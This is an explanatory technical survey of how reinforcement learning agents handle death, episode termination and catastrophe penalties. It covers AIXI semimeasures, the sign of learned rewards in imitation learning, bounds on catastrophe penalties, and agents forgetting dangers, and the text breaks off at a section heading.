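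At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Each of its hypotheses about the environment assigns a probability to every possible next percept. These probabilities normally sum to 1, but for some hypotheses the sum is smaller, because a program can get stuck and never produce another percept. AIXI can't discard such programs because no algorithm can determine which programs always supply a complete set of probabilities, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI therefore has to use semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that they may sum to less than 1.

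For example, a hypothesis might give one percept a probability of 0.6, another 0.3, and all others 0. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that no percept arrives. They call this death because the agent is a rule for choosing an action from a history that ends in a percept. If no new percept arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again.

Their Theorem 5 shows that this kind of death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward. They take an environment whose percept probabilities sum to less than 1 and add one percept, which appears with exactly the missing probability, gives a reward of 0 and then repeats forever. The extra percept adds new terms to the value of a policy, but each one is multiplied by a reward of 0, so every policy keeps its value. An agent that maximizes value will therefore behave as if death gives a reward of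 0, although nobody specified that number and the agent needs no explicit concept of death.

### When death is the worst outcome and when it is the best

The next two theorems are about a version of the agent that knows the true environment. If an action leads to certain death, every later percept has probability 0, so the action's value is 0 whatever the rewards are. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise there is nothing to decide. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that value must be positive, so the agent never takes the fatal action (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that might keep the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available (Theorem 8).

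These theorems cover only immediate and certain death. An agent can accept a serious risk of death even when all its rewards are positive. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. They weight the rewards by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves them positive, but the safe action is then worth 0.4 and the risky one 1.4/3, or about 0.47, so the agent prefers a 50% chance of death at every step.

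Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device that doesn't require designers to specify a forbidden action in advance. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that a safe way for it to end itself is hard to design.

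Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should be read as a chance of death, because they know of no strong argument that the two tend to match. It could equally mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. One way to handle this ignorance is to assume the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. If rewards are never negative and 0 is among them, the worst continuation is 0 forever, and the result is the same as for death.

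With negative rewards, however, the worst continuation is receiving the lowest reward forever, so the agent can no longer use the missing probability to avoid negative rewards. Adding a constant to all rewards then makes no difference, because the lowest reward shifts by the same amount. The suicidal behavior in Theorem 8 therefore depends on interpreting the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

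### Agents that have always survived

AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it must estimate the chance of death from its own history. Suppose it has only two hypotheses. Under the risky one, each step carries a 10% chance of death. Under the safe one, the agent never dies, and the percepts keep the same relative probabilities but are scaled up to sum to 1. The risky hypothesis gives survival 0.9 times the probability that the safe one does, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds on the risky hypothesis by 0.9.

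If the odds start out even, they are about 194 to 1 in favor of safety after the agent survives 50 steps. Its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 0.05%, even if the true risk is 10%. Theorem 10 shows that the weight of a risky hypothesis never rises relative to that of its safe counterpart, and falls whenever the agent survives a step that the hypothesis considers risky. Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from it. Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death, for the actions it takes, tends to 0 whatever the true risk.

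Theorem 11 requires the true environment to be computable, and it relies on the particular weights that AIXI starts with, so it doesn't hold for every agent that learns by Bayes' rule. It also describes only agents that survive. With a true risk of death of 10% per step, about one agent in 194 would live through the 50 steps.

The theorem doesn't apply to actions the agent never takes, either. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay put in perfect safety or jump off a cliff to certain death. The agent never jumps. While it stays put, the risky and safe hypotheses make the same predictions, so its experience never changes their relative probability. It can become certain that it will go on living and still believe that a jump would kill it. An agent loses its belief in the danger only if it takes risks and survives them.

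Episodic training should prevent this problem, because the fatal step stays in the data and a new episode follows, unless the learning method discards the information. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found that this information is discarded in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains robots to reach goals without a hand-written reward. For each recorded action, the method picks a state that the robot reached later in the same episode and trains the critic to recognize it as somewhere the action can lead. It picks a state h steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1).

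If the robot falls after L steps, the states before the fall account for only 1 − γ^L of this probability, a share Li and colleagues call the survival mass. The usual method scales it up to 1, just as the safe hypothesis does with the probabilities of the risky one. With γ = 0.99 and a fall after ten steps, the survival mass is about 0.096, so the method gives those ten steps roughly ten times too much weight. Robots trained this way sometimes reached the goal and then immediately fell over or ran into a wall.

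To correct this, Li and colleagues weight each training example by its survival mass. They also train a small network to predict each action's survival mass, and add the logarithm of the prediction to the action's score. The corrected method increased average survival time in all 12 simulated tasks, which had episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A humanoid robot crossing a field of pitfalls spent an average of 474 steps at its goal, up from 8. The share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at all rose in seven tasks and fell in five.

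Most of the improvement came from the predicted survival mass. In a simpler humanoid task with smaller networks, adding it to the score raised the time at the goal from 14 steps to 289, while weighting the examples alone raised it only to 28. The method counts reaching the time limit as survival, so it may still underestimate dangers after that point.

### Learned rewards that favor survival or an early end

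A designer can check the sign of a reward written by hand, but when a program learns the reward from people, the sign may be arbitrary. In one common method, people choose which they prefer from pairs of short clips of behavior, and the program finds a reward that explains their choices. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount, so the choices contain no information about the constant.

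*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. It proposes adding steps after the ending, in which the agent stays in an absorbing state and receives a reward of 0. Because the reward in these steps is fixed, the constant affects which clip has the higher total when a clip includes them. The paper suggests that this problem may be partly why researchers so often give all episodes the same length.

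Imitation learning has a similar problem. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward is usually either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Both increase with D, so the agent gets a higher reward when it resembles the expert. But if the reward after an ending is 0, the positive version also encourages the agent to keep the episode going, and the negative version encourages it to end the episode early.

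Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured how much an agent can learn from the sign of the reward alone. They fixed the discriminator's output D at 0.5 for every state and action, so the positive reward was the same at every step and carried no information about the expert. An agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that learned to copy the expert's actions directly. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent given any constant positive reward learns to keep it upright.

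Designers sometimes add such a constant on purpose and call it an alive bonus or survival bonus. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for an agent to score highly in some Atari games, such as Breakout, where longer games score more points. They wanted to study agents motivated only by curiosity, with a reward for reaching situations the agent could not predict, so they removed the end-of-episode signal and let the critic bootstrap across resets. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well.

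An alive bonus does harm when the task is to finish something. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. With an ideal discriminator and base-10 logarithms, the positive reward is then about 0.30 for the move from 1 to 2 and 0.48 for the move to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues take the reward for going back to be about 0, because the expert never does it. With γ at 0.99, the discounted return is 0.77 for copying the expert and 1.06 for the detour. At these rewards, going back and forth forever would give a return of about 15.

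### An absorbing state with a learned reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution was to stop assuming that the reward after an ending is 0. Whenever an episode reaches a terminal state, their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds a step into an absorbing state and a step from that state to itself. It does this for both the expert's episodes and the agent's. An extra input tells the networks that the state is absorbing, and all the other inputs are set to 0. The discriminator then learns a reward r_a for this state as it does for any other, and the return from the final step becomes

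r + γr_a/(1 − γ)

If the expert reaches the goal and the agent keeps going in circles, the absorbing state appears mainly in the expert's data, so r_a is high, which encourages the agent to finish. If the expert never falls but the agent does, r_a is low, which discourages falling. A constant added to all the learned rewards now also applies to r_a, so it no longer affects the choice between ending the episode and continuing. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried computing the final return directly from the formula, but training was much less stable than when the critic learned the value by bootstrapping.

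"Discriminator-Actor-Critic" (DAC) tested its method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. People had recorded 600 demonstrations using a virtual reality headset. With the positive reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely to copy the demonstrations, while DAC learned quickly.

DAC has a weakness when a task can end in more than one way. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) compared DAC with the two standard rewards and with a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. They used five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, episodes end only at the goal. In the other three, they can also end in failure, for example when the agent opens a door of the wrong color or steps into lava. The table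 gives the share of test episodes in which the agent succeeded.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In GoToDoor, the agent has to open the red one of four doors, and opening any door ends the episode. DAC succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as picking a door at random. Jena and colleagues explain that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. With γ = 0.99, that state adds 99 times its reward, r_a, to the return whichever door the agent opens, and this can outweigh the reward for choosing the right one. They used their own version of DAC, with PPO replacing the original learning algorithm, which may account for some of the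 shortfall.

Jena and colleagues also argue mathematically that the neutral reward removes both biases. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of +R for each action the expert would take and −R for any other, and they compare the expert with an agent that copies it until the last moment. But an untrained agent can't copy the expert, and nearly all its actions receive −R, so the quickest way to limit its loss is to end the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described this problem in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method that uses the same formula, and concluded that it too needs a learned absorbing state.

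### The same bias in recent driving and robotics research

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues encountered this problem in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) when they used the neutral formula to train simulated agents to drive like people in recorded traffic. The discriminator usually classified their driving as simulated, so their average reward was negative. An agent's episode ended when it collided or left the road, and the agents often learned to do this as soon as possible.

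The team's earlier work added a constant of 5 to every reward. A fixed constant is unreliable because a better discriminator gives lower rewards, which weakens the incentive to avoid a crash. They now recalculate the constant each training round to keep the average reward at a chosen target. With their earlier driving model, this change reduced the share of vehicles that collided from 1.09% to 0.67% on one data set and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. The vehicles' average distance from where the real driver ended up hardly changed on the first data set but rose from 8.5 to 9.1 meters on the second.

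The target acts as an alive bonus, and the values tested ranged from 1 to 39. Higher targets generally led to fewer collisions and fewer cars leaving the road, but above a certain point the cars drove less like the recorded ones, as survival began to outweigh realism. The best compromise was 9 on one data set and 33 on the other, so the best bonus size depends on the data.

Robot manipulation needs the opposite correction. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large pretrained robot model on tasks such as threading and assembling parts, using a reward learned from demonstrations. Success in their simulated tasks leads to an absorbing state, so if the learned rewards are positive, the robot has a reason to delay finishing the task and keep collecting them. They describe setting an upper bound on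 the learned reward and subtracting it from every reward, which makes them all negative. This is safe as long as success is the only way to end the episode. If dropping a part also ended it, the negative rewards would give the robot a reason to drop the part.

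## How large the penalty for a catastrophe state must be

If a task can end in either success or disaster, a designer can give catastrophe states their own value, low enough that the agent prefers any safe course of action to any fatal one. In Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), a method by Thomas and colleagues, an unsafe state gives a reward of −C at every step forever. They worked out how large C must be for the agent to have this preference.

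### Deriving the bound

Thomas and colleagues compare the best possible result of a fatal action with the worst possible result of a safe one. All rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and after a fatal action the agent can delay the catastrophe for at most H steps. For the car approaching a pedestrian, H is no longer than the time the car needs to stop.

At best, the agent that takes the fatal action collects r_max for H steps and then −C for ever. Its return is at most

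[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ)

An agent that takes the safe action can stay safe for ever. At worst it receives r_min at every step, which gives a return of r_min/(1 − γ). The penalty is large enough if the first return is below the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

and solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With a penalty of this size, every safe action has a higher Q-value than every fatal one, so an agent with accurate Q-values never takes a fatal action when it has a safe one. Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state that the fatal action leads to, so the exponent should strictly be H + 1, but this makes little difference. They also have to assume that some H exists, which rules out an inevitable catastrophe that the agent can postpone indefinitely.

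Adding a constant b to every reward outside the unsafe states leaves r_max − r_min unchanged and lowers the bound by b. An alive bonus of b therefore has the same effect as raising the penalty by b.

### Delay and the discount factor

The table gives the smallest sufficient C for rewards between 0 and 1. The third column gives the value of the catastrophe state, −C/(1 − γ), for γ = 0.99. A safe state is worth between 0 and 100 at the same γ.

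| Longest delay H | C at γ = 0.99 | Value of the catastrophe state | C at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | −11 | 0.01 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 | −173 | 0.11 |
| 500 steps | 151 | −15,100 | 0.65 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for only 0.66% as much as an immediate one. The penalty for a catastrophe is discounted in the same way, so a penalty 500 steps away must be about 150 times as large as an immediate one to have the same effect on the return.

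Suppose the machine from the earlier sections, which earns 1 per step and is worth 100, has a fast setting that earns 2 per step but cracks a bearing at once. The machine then breaks down for good H steps later. If the breakdown carries no penalty, the fast setting is worth 200(1 − 0.99^H), which is 19 for a delay of 10 steps, 127 for 100 steps and 199 for 500. The fast setting is worth more than normal running if the delay is 69 steps or longer, so an agent will choose it and destroy the machine even if its values are accurate and it treats the breakdown as permanent. To prevent this, the per-step penalty C must exceed 0.73 for a delay of 100 steps and 150 for a delay of 500. These figures match the bound for rewards between 1 and 2.

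Plain termination corresponds to C = 0, so only the loss of future reward deters the agent. The bound then holds only if r_min is above r_max(1 − γ^H). At γ = 0.99, r_min must be at least 10% of r_max for a delay of 10 steps, 63% for 100 steps and more than 99% for 500. If a safe step can give zero reward, the loss of future reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid the catastrophe, whatever the delay. It may still be enough in a particular task, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the agent gets the maximum reward on the way to the catastrophe and the minimum if it stays safe.

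### Putting the penalty into practice

A correct penalty only helps if the agent can tell which actions lead to catastrophe. SMBPO learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and trains its critic partly on runs simulated with that model, starting from states the agent has visited in the real environment. When a simulated run reaches an unsafe state, the critic's target uses −C/(1 − γ) as the value of that state. This lets the agent learn from failures that occur only in simulation.

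Thomas and colleagues prove a guarantee for a cautious version of this idea. Its model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and its critic computes values from the worst state in the set, so it never overestimates them. If some action has an estimated value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest estimate is safe.

The tested version is less cautious, with two changes that the proof doesn't cover. It averages over several learned models, because assuming the worst case limited exploration, and it computes C from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far.

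Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort. An episode ended at any violation, which meant touching the ground with its head for HalfCheetah and falling for the other three. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual alive bonus from those three robots' rewards because it would have built the safety objective into the task reward. The discount factor was 0.99, and the imagined runs lasted 10 steps, which worked slightly better than five.

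Over five runs per method, SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of four safe-learning methods that use no model, with far fewer violations. Some of that advantage may come from the model rather than the penalty. Comparing SMBPO with Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), the algorithm it is based on, tests the penalty more directly because MBPO is the same method with C = 0. MBPO's data efficiency was competitive, but it caused more violations.

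Thomas and colleagues also set C by hand to test the effect of its size. With a larger C, the agent committed substantially fewer violations, but its reward rose more slowly because it explored more conservatively. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses the same bound without a learned model, alongside a separate estimate of the risk of failure.

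### When outcomes are random

The bound assumes that an action always has the same result. If results vary, even careful behavior may risk catastrophe, and a penalty then lowers the value of careful actions as well as reckless ones.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension for this case but did not test it. They call an action safe if, with the best choices afterwards, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below p. Any other action must lead to an unsafe state within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. The main condition on C becomes

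C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min]/(qγ^H − p)

When p = 0 and q = 1, this is the original bound. A second condition applies, but it is weaker in the examples here.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, p = 1% and q = 50%, C must exceed 1.24 for a delay of 10 steps, about 12 times the minimum when nothing is random. For a delay of 100 steps, C must exceed 4.7. For 500 steps, no value of C satisfies the condition, because qγ^H is 0.33%, which is smaller than p.

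A larger penalty would make matters worse in that last case. Suppose one action carries a 1% risk of immediate catastrophe and another carries a 50% risk of catastrophe 500 steps from now. After discounting, the second risk weighs as much as an immediate risk of 0.33%. The agent therefore gives the first risk three times as much weight, and raising C strengthens its preference for the second action, which is far more likely to end in catastrophe.

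The condition also requires a gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions. The value q can exceed p if no action has a risk between the two. Thomas and colleagues remark that q can't exceed p, but that would make the condition impossible to meet. Without a gap, one action's risk may be just below p and another's just above it. A small difference in task reward can then outweigh the difference in risk, however large the penalty is.

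### A finite threshold

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, asked whether penalizing failure can be as good as forbidding it. They apply a single penalty when the agent fails, and the agent receives no reward after that. A single penalty of C/(1 − γ) is equivalent to a reward of −C at every step forever, so the table's per-step penalties at γ = 0.99 correspond to single penalties of 11, 173 and 15,100.

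A finite threshold provably exists for systems without randomness, provided that an agent can delay an unavoidable failure only for a limited time. Above the threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and collects as much reward as any policy that never fails. The proof divides states into those from which the agent can still avoid failure and those from which it can't. Raising the penalty lowers the values in the second group without limit, but it doesn't affect the value of safe behavior, because an agent that never fails never incurs the penalty. Once the highest value in the second group is far enough below the lowest value in the first, no optimal policy moves from the first group to the second, and raising the penalty further doesn't change optimal behavior in the first group.

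The threshold depends on the rewards and on the ratio of the time to failure, T_f, to the agent's time horizon, τ, defined by γ = e^(−1/τ). At γ = 0.99, τ is about 100 steps. The threshold grows in proportion to e^(T_f/τ), the same exponential growth as the 1/γ^H in the bound from Thomas and colleagues.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, which takes up to five units, and nothing once it is there. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while falling and then breaks. The penalty for breaking must exceed

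τ(2 − e^(−5/τ))e^(T_f/τ) − τ

where T_f is now the duration of the fall. With τ = 1, the threshold is 4.4 for a fall lasting one unit of time, 39 for three units and 295 for five. With the fall fixed at one unit, a very short-sighted robot with τ = 0.2 needs a penalty of 59. A longer horizon doesn't always help, though. At τ = 10 the threshold is 5.4, slightly higher than at τ = 1, because a far-sighted robot also counts more of the cost of driving to the far end.

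These results suggest penalizing the earliest detectable sign of an unavoidable failure. In the machine example, an engineer who can only detect the breakdown after 500 steps needs C above 150. If the engineer can detect the cracked bearing and ends the episode there, the fast setting earns 2 once instead of 100, so it needs no penalty.

The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When they rewarded it only for holding the correct orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to exceed 111, because the satellite could collect reward while moving too fast to recover. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to exceed 136.

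But a penalty can't make an agent accept a chosen amount of risk. In another of their examples, the best policy within the permitted risk takes a rewarding but fatal action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency from 0% to 100% is equally good. This is one reason to estimate risk separately from reward.

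### One penalty for every task

A threshold that depends on the task reward must be recalculated for each new task. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty large enough for any task whose rewards lie between r_min and r_max. They use no discounting and consider only policies that are certain to eventually reach an end state, either a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if the minimum is above zero.

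They define a reward for entering an unsafe state, the Minmax penalty, as the lower of r_min and

(r_min − r_max) × D/K

D is the diameter of the environment, the largest expected number of steps to an end state from any starting state under any of these policies. K is its controllability. For each pair of policies, there is a state where switching between them changes the probability of ending safely the most, and K is the smallest of these changes across all pairs. K is 1 when actions have fixed results and approaches 0 as the agent loses influence over the outcome.

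In a four-state "chain-walk", every move gives a reward of −1. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state, and the other leads to a middle state, from which the next move reaches the goal. The safe route has a total reward of −2. If entering the unsafe state gives only −1, the best policy goes there, because that ends the episode sooner. If entering it gives less than −2, the best policy goes to the goal. The formula gives the same threshold, a Minmax penalty of −2, because D is 2, K is 1 and the rewards range from −1 to 0.

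If moves go wrong with probability p < 0.5, K falls to 1 − 2p. At p = 0.25, the Minmax penalty doubles to −4. At p = 0.5, both actions are equally likely to end in the unsafe state, so K is 0 and the formula no longer gives a penalty.

The Minmax penalty is large enough for the least favorable task in the range, but many tasks need less. For example, if the two moves to the goal had zero reward, even a penalty of 0.5 would keep the agent out of the unsafe state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that any penalty weaker than the Minmax penalty produces an unsafe policy, whatever the task rewards are, is therefore too strong.

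Without discounting, the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially with the delay before the catastrophe. If actions have fixed results and rewards span a range of 1, a task that can last 500 steps needs a one-time penalty of 500, compared with 15,100 for a 500-step delay when γ is 0.99.

Calculating D and K requires knowing the results of every policy, so the practical method estimates the penalty during training. It tracks the highest and lowest values the critic has produced and sets the reward for entering an unsafe state to the lowest minus the highest. Each accidental visit can reduce the lowest value and so increase the next penalty.

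Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a gridworld in which the agent starts next to lava and has a 25% chance of making a random move. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. When they made random moves more likely, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer routes, but it still fell into the lava more often.

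Another test used a robot that had to reach goals without touching obstacles. The comparison methods, including two that limit a separate safety cost, all learned policies that earned reward quickly but often crashed. With the learned penalty, the robot failed far less often, but its returns were also lower because the reward encouraged driving straight at the goal. The method works only when entering an unsafe state ends the episode, and it treats all unsafe states as equally bad.

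### Problems with a huge penalty

The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* supports using the same policy for every penalty above the threshold, so a designer could choose an enormous penalty without calculating the threshold. The theorem assumes that the agent computes its values exactly in a world without randomness, and agents that learn from experience don't meet those conditions.

The critic is usually a single neural network that estimates the values of all states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the values of safe states lie between 0 and 100. If a catastrophe is worth −15,100, a 1% error in that value is larger than the whole range of safe values. *Safe Value Functions* warns that very large penalties can cause numerical problems of this kind as well as poor exploration, and predicts that the smallest sufficient penalty will work best. It leaves open whether any finite penalty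 guarantees safety when a network estimates the values, because changing the network's output for unsafe states also changes its output for safe ones. In practice, large penalties slowed learning for both SMBPO and the lava agent.

Many algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random, which helps exploration. The temperature sets the weight of this bonus. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/temperature), so even a very bad action keeps some probability. If a safe action's Q-value is 5 higher than a fatal one's, the agent takes the fatal action 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 27% of the time at a temperature of 5.

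Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty reproduces a strict ban on failure in such algorithms. A large enough penalty can bring the probability of a fatal action below any chosen level, and once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the agent's most likely action is safe. SMBPO is built on Soft Actor-Critic, which is one of these algorithms, so the bound on C gives fatal actions a lower value than safe ones but doesn't stop the agent from occasionally choosing a fatal action at random.

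The randomness helps by drawing the agent away from states where few safe actions are left. Massiani and colleagues trained Hopper with a penalty of 500 for falling and then disturbed its actions. Robots trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances, but they hopped more slowly, and some had learned to stand still and collect the alive bonus.

An infinite penalty fails if no policy is certain to avoid the catastrophe, because every policy is then worth minus infinity and the agent has no reason to prefer a 1% risk to a 99% risk. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason within a cost limit, uses a penalty that grows without bound, so it has to exclude this case. It sets the limit according to the costs of correct answers from a model trained by imitation, so that at least one policy is known to meet it.

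Changing the discounting is an alternative to a larger penalty. For a delay of 500 steps, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the C needed from 151 to 0.65. *RECREG* (2026) uses "eventual discounting", which applies the discount factor only at steps in unsafe states, so a violation carries the same penalty however late it comes. *RECREG* proves that, for any chosen risk level, the optimal policy under this rule keeps the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state below that level from the largest possible set of starting states.

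A designer can also keep the penalty separate from the task reward. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains a filter that replaces dangerous actions before they reach the robot. The filter's own reward is 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) at failure, which ends the run. This is equivalent to C = 1. Because every safe step gives the same reward, r_max − r_min is 0 and the bound on C is −1 for any delay, so C = 1 is more than enough.

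The filter also treats an action as a failure if its learned model can't predict the result well. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated walking robot, the method reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with three other methods. One of the three, which had no safety mechanism, earned more reward on both tasks.

### Shrinking later rewards instead of adding a penalty

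Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, don't charge the agent for a violation at all. They reduce the weight of the current reward and of everything that follows it. A factor α equals 1 on a normal step and lies between 0 and 1 on a step that breaks a limit. The critic's target becomes

αr + γαV(s′)

In the experiments, α is exp(−λc), where c measures the size of the violation and λ sets the severity of the penalty. The factors from successive violations multiply. With α = 0.9, a single violation reduces the value of a machine worth 100 to 90, and a violation at every step reduces it to 0.9/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 8.3.

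Rewards must not be negative, because reducing negative future rewards would make a violation attractive, just as it makes death attractive to the agents in the previous section. With non-negative rewards, the harshest possible violation sets α to 0 and leaves a value of 0, so it deters the agent no more than a catastrophe state with C = 0 and has the same weakness when the harm is delayed. For example, if the fast setting earns 2 per step for 100 steps and α is 0 from then on, the fast setting is worth 127, compared with 100 for normal running.

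Milosevic and colleagues prove that their rule corresponds to maximizing reward under a limit on risk. The agent must survive until a random time with at least a given probability. Its chance of surviving each step is α, and the random time arrives at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, that time usually comes well before step 500, so a policy certain to end in catastrophe at step 500 counts as surviving with probability 99.3%.

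Adding a constant η to every reward before multiplying by α makes survival count for more, so η acts as an alive bonus. If a catastrophe permanently sets α to 0, η must exceed the same bound as C to guarantee that the agent avoids the catastrophe. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 0.11, 1.7 or 151, depending on the delay.

In the main experiments, Milosevic and colleagues trained three simulated human bodies, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, to walk. The reward was 1 minus the effort, and violations covered walking speed, the force of the feet on the ground, joint torques and muscle use. The 1 in the reward already favored survival, so η could stay at 0. They compared their algorithm, VT-MPO, with an established method that adjusts the weight on effort during training to produce natural walking.

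The score is the share of each stride that stayed close to recordings of real people. For the three bodies, VT-MPO scored 75.9%, 70.1% and 62.9%, and the established method scored 75.8%, 69.3% and 64.6%. Training was more stable with VT-MPO, and on the 90-muscle body it reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. Each figure comes from only three runs.

Milosevic and colleagues also used eight standard safety tasks that limit the total cost of violations. VT-MPO gave the best overall balance of reward and cost among the methods tested. The total cost and α don't generally determine each other, because the total cost adds violations together while α multiplies their effects. On a task in which a simulated car has to press buttons, a second version of the method either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. Where unsafe actions must never occur, they recommend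 adding a mechanism that blocks those actions, or using one instead, because the method only discourages violations.

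## Estimating the risk of catastrophe apart from reward

A penalty deters an agent only while its critic gives a low estimate for the states that lead to the catastrophe. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that agents based on neural networks can lose this low estimate because they have learned to avoid the danger. They added a second network, trained on its own data, to predict danger. Later work on dead-ends (irrecoverable states) defined this second estimate exactly, as the probability of a bad ending.

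### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

A deep Q-network (DQN) trains on a replay buffer of recent steps. An untrained agent has many accidents, so the buffer contains many steps that led to one, and the network learns low values for them. The agent then avoids those steps, and safe ones gradually replace them in the buffer. A buffer that holds a million steps contains no accidents after a million safe steps in a row. Training continues to change the network's weights, which all the estimates share, so the estimates for dangerous actions can drift with no target to correct them. Once one drifts high enough, the agent tries that action again and has another accident.

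In the machine example, after a long period without wrecks, the critic no longer trains on targets that keep its estimate for wrecking at 10. If that estimate drifts above the 100 for running, the agent wrecks a machine. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty affects the critic only through steps it still trains on. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, since accidents become a vanishing share of the data. An agent that stores its values in a table doesn't forget this way, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

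Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, plus some random noise. The reward is the player's position, but going past either end kills the player and ends the episode. The best policy is to climb to a certain point and turn back. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with more training it ended up always moving right, over the edge. Almost all of its recent experience supported the rule that further right is better.

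They found a similar pattern in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent earns 1 per step for balancing a pole on a moving cart. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN ended up failing at a constant rate. They suggest that a robot barber could learn the same mistake if customers reward closer and closer shaves.

Forgetting remains common in newer systems. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that how much a reinforcement learning system forgets depends strongly on settings such as buffer size and how often the network trains.

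### A network that only predicts danger

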